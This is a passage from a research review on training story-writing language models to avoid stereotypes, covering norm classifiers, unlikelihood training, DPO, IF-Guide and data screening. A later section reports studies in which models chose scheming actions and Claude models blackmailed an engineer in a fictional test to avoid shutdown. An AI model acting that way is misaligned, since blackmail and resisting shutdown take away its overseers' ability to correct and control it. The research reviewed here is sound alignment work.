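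Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Norms from Stories*, took 1,387 sentences from *Goofus and Gallant* comic strips published between 1995 and 2017. They replaced the boys' names with pronouns so that a classifier could not rely on the names. They call conduct "normative" if it conforms to a society's expectations and "non-normative" if it violates them. A BERT model trained on half of the sentences classified 90.8% of the other half correctly. Twenty people who did the same task agreed with the comic 81.8% of the time.

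The researchers then tried the classifiers on two other kinds of story. One set came from *Plotto*, a 1928 book of plot ideas for writers, and the other from fans' plot summaries of science fiction such as *Star Trek*. Without further training, the best accuracy was 74.1% on *Plotto* and 73.1% on science fiction. After training on some labelled sentences from each set, it rose to 83.8% and 87.4%.

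The first *Plotto* result is weaker than it looks. The published precision and recall imply that about 74% of the test sentences had the same label, so a program that always gave that label would have been just as accurate. For science fiction, the more common label covered only about 62% of the sentences, so some knowledge did carry over. Both tests were also fairly easy, because Frazier and colleagues kept only sentences on which nearly all of the human labellers agreed. They had already cut *Plotto* from 1,462 plots to 900 by removing the overtly racist and misogynistic ones, along with some others, so the *Plotto* test left out the material that matters most for finding stereotypes.

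A later version of the dataset adds pictures and reasons. *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment* (Al Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues, 2025) presents the 1,387 texts together with 819 images. A text classifier trained on 832 of the sentences reached 94% accuracy. On the 819 newer panels alone, with 655 for training, the best text classifier reached only 73%, a drop that seems too large to be explained by the smaller training set. Adding the images raised accuracy to 77%. A program that detects positive and negative feeling classified only 62% of the full set correctly, which suggests that bad conduct is not the same as unpleasant language.

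The researchers also wanted to record which principle, such as being responsible, each boy had followed or broken. Online workers chose from a list of 27 principles but agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.54), so GPT-4o did the labelling instead. In a check of 100 panels, reviewers accepted at least one of the two principles GPT-4o suggested for 93% of the panels and both for 61%.

### Using the classifier to train other programs

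A classifier of conduct can supply the reward when a language model writes stories. Peng, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing Non-Normative Text Generation from Language Models*, first fine-tuned a small GPT-2 on one of three story collections. The model then continued sentences from that collection, and a classifier labelled each continuation. A non-normative label added a penalty to the training loss. People judged samples from before and after this treatment:

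| Stories | Non-normative before | Non-normative after | Sentences in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROCStories | 58% | 23% | 50 |
| *Plotto* | 73% | 53% | 50 |
| Science fiction | 27% | 18% | 300 |

The text remained about as fluent as before. However, the largest improvement came from a classifier trained on new labels rather than on *Goofus and Gallant*. Peng and colleagues collected these labels for ROCStories because the classifier trained on the comic did not transfer well to those stories.

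The classifier trained on the comic has also guided game-playing agents. In *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues, 2021), one game cast the agent as a superhero who had to stop a bank robbery. The quickest way to win was to beat up an informant and shoot the robber, and an agent trained only on the game's points learned to do that. When the researchers multiplied the points by the classifier's rating of each action, the agent almost always took the peaceful route.

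In another game, a post office clerk lost points by stopping to help people. Multiplying the points by the rating had almost no effect. Using the rating to change the probability of each action directly made the clerk help much more, but the clerk earned only about 40% of the best score for its work.

The classifier's ratings depended heavily on wording. Online workers had written three descriptions of each action. With one set, the classifier mislabelled some actions and the superhero mixed peaceful actions with violent ones. On average, the classifier rated annoying teammates and making fun of others as more good than bad, and walking south as more bad than good. An agent guided by such a classifier can behave better overall, but a developer could not safely use it to decide which sentences in a novel to penalise.

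### Three ways to train against a text

Unlikelihood training penalises the model for giving an unwanted token a high probability p. The penalty is

−log(1 − p)

If the model gives "thieves" a probability of 0.9 after "Hill people are", the penalty is 2.30. At a probability of 0.1, it is only 0.11. Welleck and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, developed the method to stop models from repeating themselves, so their unwanted tokens were ones that had already appeared in the text. They added the penalty to the ordinary loss:

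L = −log p(correct token) − α Σ log(1 − p(c))

where the sum covers the unwanted tokens c, and α sets the strength of the penalty. In a second version, which *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) also describes, the model writes its own continuations and the penalty applies to the phrases it repeats. A developer could similarly have a model write tales and penalise the biased passages in them.

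The probability taken from an unwanted word has to go somewhere, and the penalty does not specify where. Ordinary training lowers the probability of every word except the correct one. With α = 1 and one unwanted word of probability p, unlikelihood training multiplies this downward push on the remaining words by

1 − p / (1 − p)

When p is 0.1, the result is 0.89, so little changes. When p is 0.9, it is −8, so training pushes irrelevant words up eight times as hard as it would otherwise push them down. As a result, a model could stop calling hill people thieves but start calling them something meaningless. *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022) gives this effect as a reason the token-by-token version works poorly.

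Preference pairs avoid this problem by supplying an alternative. Each pair has the same opening and two continuations, one biased and one not. After "The grain was gone, and the miller's daughter", for example, the biased continuation might have her weep under an oak and the other have her follow the cart tracks. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses the loss

L = −log σ(β(g − b))

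Here g is the change in the log probability of the good continuation since this training began, b is the same change for the biased continuation, β is a constant, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start, g and b are both 0 and the loss is 0.69. With β = 1, the loss falls to 0.13 if g rises to 1 and b falls to −1. But it also falls to 0.13 if g falls to −1 and b to −3, because the loss depends only on g − b. The loss can therefore fall while the model becomes less likely to write either continuation.

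The third way, which Peng and colleagues used, is to train a classifier on the biased stories. The classifier then scores the language model's own writing, and those scores serve as the reward the language model learns from. This method needs no matching pairs, but the language model can also learn the classifier's mistakes.

### The ordinary words in a biased story

Most of the words in a biased story have nothing to do with the bias. Suppose the miller's tale has 1,000 tokens and the narrator's remark about hill people takes up eight of them. If a developer applied unlikelihood training to the whole tale, 992 of the penalties would fall on the descriptions of the oak, the horse and the cart tracks, and on ordinary grammar.

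The sizes of the penalties make this worse. A model is usually most confident about ordinary words. It might give "the" a probability of 0.9 after "the pedlar fell to" and give "thieves" only 0.1 after "Hill people are". The penalty for "the" would then be about 22 times as large, and the resulting push on the model nine times as strong. Training would damage the model's English before it did much to reduce the prejudice.

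Preference pairs reduce the problem if the two continuations are nearly identical apart from the bias. If a story isn't part of such a pair, the developer has to find which tokens are responsible for the bias.

### How IF-Guide finds the responsible tokens

Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, looked for such tokens using influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if its training data were different. They worked with toxic web text, not stories. The standard approach, which scores whole documents, failed. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest scores and retraining a small model reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of the documents reduced it by 33% but lowered the model's accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage from a novel by 13%.

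Their own method has five steps:

1. Collect a set of toxic continuations and a set of harmless ones.
2. For each token in the training data, estimate how much learning it makes the toxic continuations more likely, and subtract the same estimate for the harmless ones. Words like "the" help with both, so the subtraction largely cancels them out.
3. Rank the documents by how many tokens score in the top 1% and by the sum of those scores, so that documents with many influential tokens come first.
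4. Go down the ranking and select the high-scoring tokens and their immediate neighbours, up to 2% of all tokens.
5. Train the model to predict the other tokens as usual and to avoid predicting the selected ones.

The loss for the last step is

L = −Σ log p(ordinary tokens) + λ Σ log p(selected tokens)

The second part is the ordinary loss with its sign reversed, and λ sets its strength. The push against a selected token is proportional to 1 − p, rather than p as in unlikelihood training, so it is strong even for a word like "thieves" that the model already gives a low probability. It also doesn't fade as p falls. The unlikelihood penalty approaches zero as p does, but log p falls without limit, so the model can always lower its loss by making a selected token less likely.

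Coalson and colleagues trained models on a billion tokens of web text and compared IF-Guide with other treatments. The table gives results for a model with a billion parameters. The model wrote 25 short continuations for each prompt, and the score is the toxicity of the worst continuation, from 0 to 1, averaged across prompts. A second classifier measured implicit toxicity, which includes stereotyping without abusive words.

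| Treatment | Toxicity | Implicit toxicity | Last word of a novel passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.585 | 0.548 | 50.9% |
| Removal with a word list | 0.458 | 0.450 | 49.8% |
| Removal with a toxicity classifier | 0.375 | 0.404 | 49.1% |
| Preference pairs (DPO) | 0.437 | 0.401 | 54.4% |
| Reward model that steers each word | 0.162 | 0.286 | 52.2% |
| IF-Guide | 0.118 | 0.245 | 46.4% |

IF-Guide reduced toxicity far more than removal or preference pairs did. It differs from removal both in the text it selects and in what it does with that text, so the table does not show how much each difference contributed. Its lead was smaller for implicit toxicity, the measure closest to stereotypes. It also reduced fluency the most. Accuracy on the novel passages fell by 4.5 percentage points, and the loss on ordinary web text rose from 2.93 to 3.10. The larger models in the study lost more fluency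 than the smaller ones, and Coalson and colleagues think this is probably because there was little training data. They expect the method to work well with the much larger training sets that developers use.

IF-Guide took less compute when applied to models that had already finished ordinary pretraining, and it still cut toxicity to between a third and a fifth of its former level, with almost no loss of fluency. Using a much smaller model to score tokens also shortened the search. Scoring a billion tokens on one powerful graphics processor took 145 hours with a billion-parameter model but 7.5 hours with the smaller one, which chose tokens that worked about as well.

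To adapt the method to stories, a developer could replace the toxic and harmless continuations with tales in which sisters wait and tales in which they act. The subtraction in step 2 would then cancel the vocabulary the two sets share. But a skew in who rescues whom is spread over thousands of tales, so a list limited to the top 2% of tokens might contain "wept" and "princess" without capturing the pattern. A model trained to avoid those words would use them less often but keep the skew.

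### Whose manners?

Labels of bad conduct carry their own bias. Frazier and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier reflects Western, specifically American, norms. They left out strips from before 1995 because the comic's conventions had changed since the 1940s. People in the United States labelled their other test sentences. In Science Friday's *Storytelling Teaches Robots Right and Wrong* (2016), a radio interview, the host asked Riedl whether he was putting his own values into the robot. Riedl answered that the values would be those of "whomever we choose to tell the stories".

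This is a practical problem for a diverse story corpus. Suppose the comic taught children to look adults in the eye. A classifier trained on it could mark a polite child in a Korean or Nigerian story as rude for looking down, and negative training would then make the model less likely to write about such children. In trying to remove prejudice, the developer would have reduced the corpus's coverage of other cultures.

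Norms can also be unjust. Peng and colleagues stress that non-normative conduct is not necessarily immoral, since the term refers only to what a group expects. Huckleberry Finn breaks his town's norms when he helps a man escape from slavery, and he believes he is doing wrong. A classifier that had learned obedience from a children's comic could penalise the disobedient heroines in Toro Isaza and colleagues' fairy tales, even though a corpus needs more heroines like them.

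Developers can retrain the classifier on another society's labels, as Frazier and colleagues reply, but Peng and colleagues note that such datasets are hard to obtain. Developers could also use stories without selecting them. The Science Friday interview included an argument that "cherry picking" could unintentionally reinforce certain behaviour and that the computer should find what it needs for itself. However, an unselected corpus still contains norms, including the ones that led to the screening. A narrower set of labels avoids much of the difficulty. People from different societies may disagree about whether a child should interrupt an adult, but a developer who wants to reduce stereotypes has no need to penalise interruptions.

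### Can the model still write a villain?

Fiction depends on bad conduct. In the theory of storytelling behind *Plotto*, conflict results when a purpose meets an obstacle. Before the treatment, people judged 73% of the sentences that Peng and colleagues' *Plotto* model wrote to be non-normative. If training had removed all of these, the model would have lost most of the book's plots. Peng and colleagues also point out that heroes often have to use violence for good ends. Their tests measured how much bad conduct was left and how fluent the text was, but not whether it still made good stories.

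The classifier processed one sentence at a time. In one published example of non-normative text, a character slams a door behind some people and locks it. Whether this is wrong depends on who the people are and whether something is chasing them, which the sentence alone may not show.

Penalising villainy is also a poor way to reduce stereotypes. Suppose that hill people are villains in 60% of their appearances and other characters in 20%. If training halves both rates, to 30% and 10%, hill people are still three times as likely to be villains. To remove the stereotype, the developer has to make the two rates equal, which is possible without reducing the total number of villains.

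A model trained against bad text may retain some ability to write it. Coalson and colleagues found a direction in their model's internal numbers that seemed to suppress toxicity. When they pushed the numbers the opposite way, the toxicity score rose to 1.0, the maximum. A novelist with access to the model's internals could perhaps use this to write a nastier character, but continuous abuse does not make a convincing villain. Someone using an ordinary chat window could not change these numbers directly.

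### Acts, characters or the narrator's opinion

The extent of this damage depends on what the labels describe. In the comic, they describe characters, so everything Goofus does counts as bad, which works because neither boy ever changes. In the version of the miller's tale with the apology, labelling the miller as bad would penalise his plea for forgiveness along with his accusation, although the plea is the part most worth learning. Labelling characters is especially risky when a corpus is already biased. If most of its thieves are pedlars from the hills, the penalised passages will mostly feature hill people, and the model will learn to write about them less.

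Labels on acts can separate the accusation from the apology, but they need to be finer than whole sentences. Al Nahian and colleagues give the example of a boy who tells his father he is sorry because he thinks he broke his camera. Breaking the camera is bad and owning up to it is good, and their classifier struggled with the combination. For the science fiction summaries, Frazier and colleagues split such sentences by hand. But even if every act were labelled perfectly, the villain's crimes would still be penalised, however strongly the story condemned them.

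For a stereotype such as "Hill people are thieves from the cradle", the best label is one that records the narrator's opinion. The developer would penalise the sentence when the narration endorses it, but not when a miller shouts it and turns out to be wrong, so the model could still write a bigoted miller. This requires a reader that considers the whole story, and satire would still mislead it. When the reader is unsure whether a story endorses a prejudice, the developer can leave the passage out of the negative examples, because training against it could do more harm than leaving it out.

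In the story of the brother and sister, no sentence recommends that she wait to be rescued, so the narrator's opinion can't be used to decide what to penalise. Labels on acts and characters can't settle that either, but they are useful for counting who does what. A developer who finds too many waiting sisters could write preference pairs that favour an ending in which the sister follows the cart tracks. But if every pair favours that ending, the loss keeps falling as waiting sisters become rarer, even after the two endings are equally common. The developer therefore has to count rescuers in the model's own stories during training and stop when the share of women among them reaches the target.

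## Does changing the training stories change what the finished model writes?

Counting the rescuers in a model's own stories would also be a good way to test the other treatments. A developer could pretrain one model on an unscreened story corpus and another on the screened version, have each write thousands of stories, and compare who acts, who waits and who gets punished. No one appears to have published such an experiment. The available evidence comes from models that score sentences, complete phrases, answer multiple-choice questions or draw pictures.

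### The closest experiment

Trhlik and colleagues came closest to testing this, using small models that they pretrained on text that included children's books. Besides swapping genders, they tested removing or rewriting the sentences that classifiers had flagged as toxic or hateful, about 3.4% of the total. They trained one model on the corpus without these sentences, another on a version in which Llama 3.3 had rewritten them, and a third on a corpus from which they had removed an equal number of harmless sentences.

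Removing the toxic sentences made the model prefer stereotypical sentences considerably less often, and slightly lowered its scores for grammar and general knowledge. Removing harmless sentences lowered those scores just as much but reduced the bias less, so the toxic sentences themselves must have caused some of the bias. Rewriting reduced the bias surprisingly little, perhaps because Llama added biases of its own. But in Maini and colleagues' experiment on harmful requests, rewriting helped and removal alone did not. Whether removal or rewriting works better may depend on which behaviour a developer wants to change.

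As with the gender swaps, the researchers only recorded which of two sentences a model preferred. Muthukumarana and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found no significant correlation between standard bias tests and measures of bias in longer texts, including bedtime stories. A better score on such a test is weak evidence that a model writes less biased stories.

### Cleaning a dataset in four steps

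In *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (December 2025), Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues built a four-step pipeline that treats text for bias related to gender, age or religion. They tested the treated text on larger models, with up to 8 billion parameters. The text was Small Heap, a 50-million-token sample of web pages, news and Wikipedia, so this study isn't about stories either.

The first step produces a list of words that identify each group. GPT-4.1 suggested 300 words per group in each of 15 runs, and a person removed the unsuitable ones. A word had to refer to the group unambiguously and without relying on a stereotype, so "nurse" could not stand for women. The final gender list had 142 word pairs, but the list for middle-aged people had only 19 words.

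The second step measures representation bias with the score

DR = ½ Σ |sᵢ − 1/M|

where M is the number of groups and sᵢ is group i's share of all the identifying words in the text. For two groups, DR is simply the distance of either share from one half, so it can't exceed 0.5. Small Heap contained 592,243 male words and 235,461 female ones. The male share was 71.6%, which gives a DR of 0.216.

The third step deletes sentences that contain strong stereotypes. A small language model picks out sentences that may contain one. A larger model then labels features of the wording, such as how far the sentence generalises and whether the description is favourable. A formula converts these labels into a strength score from 0 to 1, and the pipeline deletes every sentence that scores above a threshold. On 134 sentences from Small Heap, adding the strength score raised accuracy from 68.7% to 79.9% at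 the best threshold. For gender, the pipeline deleted 13,452 sentences, less than 3% of those that mentioned men or women. The pipeline checks one sentence at a time, so it would catch "Hill people are thieves from the cradle" but could miss the same idea if the narrator spread it over two sentences.

The fourth step swaps words to balance the groups, and Görge and colleagues compared two ways of doing it. The simple method changes a sentence about the larger group with a probability of one half and picks the new word at random from the list. The context-aware method skips sentences that seem to be about politics or history, and swaps only as many of the others as it needs to balance the groups. A language model usually chooses the new word and then checks the result for grammatical and factual errors. Both methods replace the original sentence instead of adding a copy. One reviewer checked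 100 sentences for each attribute and counted how often each method was right to swap a word or leave a sentence alone, and made any swap correctly.

| Attribute | DR before | DR, simple | DR, context-aware | Correct, simple | Correct, context-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.216 | 0.121 | 0.080 | 40% | 77% |
| Age | 0.355 | 0.054 | 0.334 | 23% | 78% |
| Religion | 0.409 | 0.217 | 0.378 | 6% | 46% |

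The simple method probably overcorrected for gender, since changing half of the male words would leave about 296,000 of them against 532,000 female ones. For age and religion, the context-aware method found few sentences it could safely change. Writers often reveal an engineer's gender in passing, with a pronoun, but they rarely mention a character's religion unless it matters. Fairy tales probably also identify characters as hill people only when it matters to the story.

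### A comparison that most earlier studies left out

Görge and colleagues then fine-tuned three models on the text they had treated for gender: Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Most earlier studies had compared a model fine-tuned on treated text only with the same model before fine-tuning. If bias fell, the cause could have been the treatment or simply the additional training. Görge and colleagues therefore used three baselines:

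- the model before any fine-tuning
- the model after fine-tuning on a similar amount of untreated text
- the model after fine-tuning on a gender-neutral version of Small Heap from an earlier study, in which "he" and "she" had become "they"

Much of the apparent reduction in bias came from fine-tuning itself, since fine-tuning on untreated text reduced bias even more than fine-tuning on text treated with context-aware swaps. On a test built from Reddit comments, where 0 means no measurable bias, Llama 3.1 scored −4.75 before fine-tuning, −1.55 after fine-tuning on the treated text, and −1.16 after fine-tuning on the untreated text. Without the last figure, the swaps would have appeared to remove two thirds of the bias. On a test with questions about ambiguous situations, the bias score fell from 0.112 to 0.077 with the treated text and to 0.016 with the untreated text.

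Görge and colleagues designed a simpler test in which the benefit of the treatment was clearer. The models completed sentences such as "The nurse is a" 100 times for each of 20 jobs, half stereotypically male and half stereotypically female. The table gives the DR of Llama 3.1's completions and the gender they favoured. HellaSwag is a test of common sense in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a situation.

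| Text used for fine-tuning | Male-stereotyped jobs | Female-stereotyped jobs | HellaSwag accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.29, male | 0.21, female | 60.0% |
| Untreated | 0.30, male | 0.10, female | 53.6% |
| Gender-neutral | 0.27, male | 0.05, female | 54.9% |
| Simple swaps | 0.14, female | 0.35, female | 54.0% |
| Context-aware swaps | 0.03, male | 0.24, female | 54.6% |

For the male-stereotyped jobs, context-aware swaps reduced the skew from 0.29 to 0.03, meaning the male share of the gendered words fell from 79% to 53%. Untreated text did not have this effect, so the improvement came from the swaps.

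The skew for female-stereotyped jobs rose slightly, from 0.21 to 0.24, although fine-tuning on untreated text had halved it. This is probably because the swaps went only one way, putting women into sentences about engineers but never men into sentences about nurses. Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 became much more likely to complete the female-stereotyped sentences with women. Qwen3 also went from favouring men in the male-stereotyped jobs (0.14) to favouring women by about as much (0.15).

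Treating the text to reduce bias did not cause Llama 3.1's drop in accuracy on HellaSwag. Accuracy fell from 0.60 to 0.55 after fine-tuning on treated text, and to 0.54 after fine-tuning on untreated text.

The study reports a single result for each version of a model, so some of the small differences may be due to chance. The treated text, about 19 million tokens, was also tiny compared with the models' pretraining data. Görge and colleagues suggest that deleting stereotypes from such a small fine-tuning dataset may do little if the model has already learned them. A developer who fine-tunes a model on screened stories will probably face the same problem. Fine-tuning a second copy on the unscreened stories would show what the screening contributed.

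### Removing bad portrayals or adding good ones

The clearest comparison of removing bad examples with adding good ones uses text about AI systems. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model trained on text about scheming machines becomes more likely to choose such behaviour itself. The study compared four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, each trained on about 550 billion tokens, mostly web text.

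One version trained on ordinary text. Another trained on text from which a keyword filter had removed most discussion of AI, including neutral articles as well as villains such as HAL 9000. The filter flagged 9.3% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining, and the researchers replaced these with other web pages. The remaining two versions trained on the ordinary text plus about 5.5 billion tokens of documents written by language models, or roughly 1% of the total. These documents portrayed AI systems behaving badly for one version and behaving well for the other.

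The researchers tested the models on 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering a good and a bad action. In one, an AI designs its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The researchers had based the added documents on 2,671 of the questions and used none of the other 1,503. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action. The last column gives the rates after post-training, with a prompt telling the model to be helpful, honest and harmless.

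| Pretraining text | Questions behind the documents | Separate questions | Questions behind the documents, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Bad portrayals added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Good portrayals added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Adding good portrayals worked much better than removing discussion of AI, even on questions that had no matching documents. It also slightly lowered the average score on seven tests of general ability, by two to four percentage points.

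A model that picked answers at random would choose the bad action 50% of the time, so the rates of 45% and 51% for the other models suggest little preference either way rather than malice. The filter also removed good and neutral portrayals, so the experiment does not show what would happen if a developer removed only the bad ones.

Many of the good documents also show an AI considering the bad action and then deciding against it. The model trained on filtered text had seen hardly any such decisions. In this respect, the good documents are more like the version of the miller's tale in which he accuses the pedlar and later begs his pardon than like a corpus with every accusation deleted.

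Oddly, the model that had read extra bad portrayals behaved better after post-training than the one trained on ordinary text, choosing the bad action 21% of the time instead of 34%. Tice and colleagues point to the earlier finding that training on toxic text from 4chan made toxicity easier to suppress later. But when they added the bad portrayals only in roughly the last tenth of pretraining, the rate after post-training was 42%. By contrast, adding good portrayals in a short extra stage at the end of pretraining gave about the same final rate, 9%, as adding them throughout.

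### Stories about well-behaved machines

Most of the added documents were not stories, although they included some science fiction passages and film plots. Tice and colleagues also tried two collections made up entirely of fiction. To make the first, language models added kind AI characters, such as a steadfast companion for Huckleberry Finn, to public-domain books. The second had 28,872 new stories about a virtuous being with an invented name. Neither worked nearly as well as the documents about specific dilemmas, although the second collection did help when the prompt told the model to answer as the virtuous being.

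The researchers suggest that fiction contains less relevant information per word because so many of its words describe scenery, plot and other characters. The documents about dilemmas also resembled the test questions much more closely than the fiction did. Both explanations are plausible, and the experiment does not distinguish between them.

Anthropic had more success with stories. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addressed a problem in which Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. The researchers suspected that the models treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way science fiction would. In a related test, a model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude.

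After further training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave, and stories about AI systems that follow it, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. In another comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. These stories narrated an AI's thoughts as it stayed calm, set boundaries or dealt with a difficult conversation, and were not about blackmail.

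Kutasov and colleagues don't know which feature of the stories mattered, and say that any stories about kind and ethical AI systems might have worked. Another of their experiments suggests that the characters' reasons are important. Training on conversations in which the AI merely avoided the bad action lowered misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. When the AI also discussed its values, the rate fell to about 3%. This may be why these stories did better than those of Tice and colleagues, in which the AI was often a minor character in a larger plot. But the two teams also used different models and tests, and nobody has compared the two kinds of story directly.

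### From machines to millers' daughters

Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a theory of how models learn from characters, gives some reason to expect similar effects for portrayals of people. It holds that a model has to simulate the characters in its training text to predict what they will say and do, and that post-training then brings out and refines one of these characters as the assistant.

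*Story Imprinting* (2026) tested a related idea by fine-tuning models on 6,000 stories about human characters. The assistant took on the behaviour of the characters who resembled it most. When a prompt led a pretrained model to play another character, that character also took on the traits of similar characters in the stories. If this also happens in fiction writing, a model trained on a thousand stories about weeping daughters will tend to make the next miller's daughter weep. Training on stories about daughters who follow the cart tracks could change that.

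Tice and colleagues wanted a model never to choose the bad action, so more good examples could only help. But a developer correcting a stereotype doesn't want every rescuer to be a woman, so adding one-sided stories could overshoot, as the one-sided swaps did in Qwen3.

The amount of new text also differs. For each of the 2,671 questions, Tice and colleagues wrote roughly 2,800 good documents about dilemmas that ordinary web pages seldom describe. Gender, by contrast, appears in almost every story. Suppose a corpus has 10,000 rescue tales and women are the rescuers in 1,000 of them. Adding 100 tales of female rescuers would enlarge the corpus by 1% but raise women's share from 10% to only 10.9%. An equal share would require 8,000 new tales.

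Choosing between two actions is also easier than writing a story, and Le Jeune and colleagues' audit showed that a model can do well on multiple-choice bias tests and still write stereotypes. A developer who adds unstereotypical tales to the training data therefore has to read the stories the model writes afterward to see whether they changed.

### Does the effect survive later training?

A change in pretraining has little value if post-training undoes it. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, all four models had the same post-training, on 2.15 million sample conversations and about 260,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The gap between the model trained on ordinary text and the one trained with added good portrayals narrowed from 36 percentage points to 25. Further fine-tuning on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and programming exercises barely changed the rates.

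Changing the pretraining text did not consistently protect the models from the effects of harmful fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned the four models on subtly bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, and all four became broadly malicious. After the medical training, the model pretrained without discussion of AI wrote that "Gender roles are essential for societal harmony and should be strictly enforced". A stereotype can therefore appear after fine-tuning on a seemingly unrelated subject.

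Kutasov and colleagues found that their improvements lasted through reinforcement learning, but they tested this on models trained with documents about the constitution, not on models trained with stories alone.

Studies disagree about how long such effects last. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reviews experiments that add documents of this kind between pretraining and post-training. In one, the effects persisted through reinforcement learning. In another, they tended to disappear when the model learned to reason through problems, and the documents brought no clear improvement in realistic conversations. Tice and colleagues did not include reasoning training, which most leading models now receive. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* cites work in which early exposure to material made a model more resistant to later fine-tuning. This is one argument for screening a corpus before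 pretraining instead of correcting the model afterwards.

The best evidence on stories about people is still Gadhia and colleagues' study of OLMo 3, which found that the base model's stereotypes about jobs persisted through post-training. This suggests that post-training would not remove a bias that screening had missed. The study doesn't show whether a balance achieved by screening would last equally well.

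### Unsafe pictures from a model that never saw any

Even removing all the unwanted material from the training data may not stop a model from producing it. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same image generator on datasets with different shares of unsafe pictures, such as those showing violence, nudity or self-harm. Each trained model generated 10,000 pictures, 9,000 of them from prompts designed to provoke unsafe results.

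| Unsafe pictures in training data | Unsafe pictures drawn |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

The classifier that sorted the training data might have missed some unsafe pictures, so the researchers also removed every picture that any of four classifiers flagged. The model still drew unsafe pictures 13.6% of the time. Part of the problem came from the component that interprets the prompt, which had been trained separately on other data. Replacing it with a version designed for safety lowered the rate from 16.6% to 9.6%. Friedrich and colleagues attribute the rest to the image generator's ability to combine things it has learned separately. A language model could likewise combine what it has learned about strangers, poverty and theft into a thieving pedlar, even if no such character appeared in its training stories.

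Further training also weakened the improvement from filtering. The researchers took the model trained on no unsafe pictures and fine-tuned it on a small set of entirely safe photographs, and the share of unsafe pictures it generated rose by 8.7 percentage points. A developer who screens a story corpus should therefore test the model again after every later training stage, even those that use only harmless text.

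Another of their comparisons supports adding good stories. They put the same 96,000 unsafe pictures into datasets of about 8 million and 1 million pictures. After the same amount of training, the model trained on the smaller dataset drew unsafe pictures 26.2% of the time, compared with 20.6% for the larger, so the share of unsafe pictures mattered more than their number. If this is also true of stories, a developer can weaken a stereotype by adding other stories as well as by removing the biased ones.

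The training data affected how often the model produced unsafe pictures only when prompts were meant to provoke them. When the prompts were harmless, about 1% of the pictures were unsafe whatever the model had trained on. Stereotypes in stories appear in response to ordinary requests, so filtering may affect them quite differently.

### When a person writes the story

Sometimes a model only helps a person write. In *Anti-stereotypical Predictive Text Suggestions Do Not Reliably Yield Anti-stereotypical Writing*, Baumler and Daumé (2024) asked 414 people to write short stories in English. Some wrote without help, while the others saw up to three suggestions for the next word, as on a phone keyboard. The suggestions either followed stereotypes about gender and sexuality or contradicted them. In a story about a president, for example, the program could suggest "he" or "she".

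Suggestions of female presidents slightly increased the share of stories about them, but people still wrote far more stories about male presidents. Suggestions that contradicted a gender stereotype did not reverse the overall skew in any of the scenarios. In some scenarios, people were more likely to accept a suggestion that matched the stereotype. The results for personality traits were mixed. For instance, people preferred to write about likeable teachers, whether the teacher was a man or a woman.

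Baumler and Daumé point out that if people accept stereotypical suggestions more readily than others, even an unbiased model will help produce biased stories. But a single suggested word has only a weak influence, and they cite research in which longer suggestions had more effect on the opinions people expressed. A parent who asks a chatbot for a whole bedtime story lets the model choose the hero unless the request specifies one.
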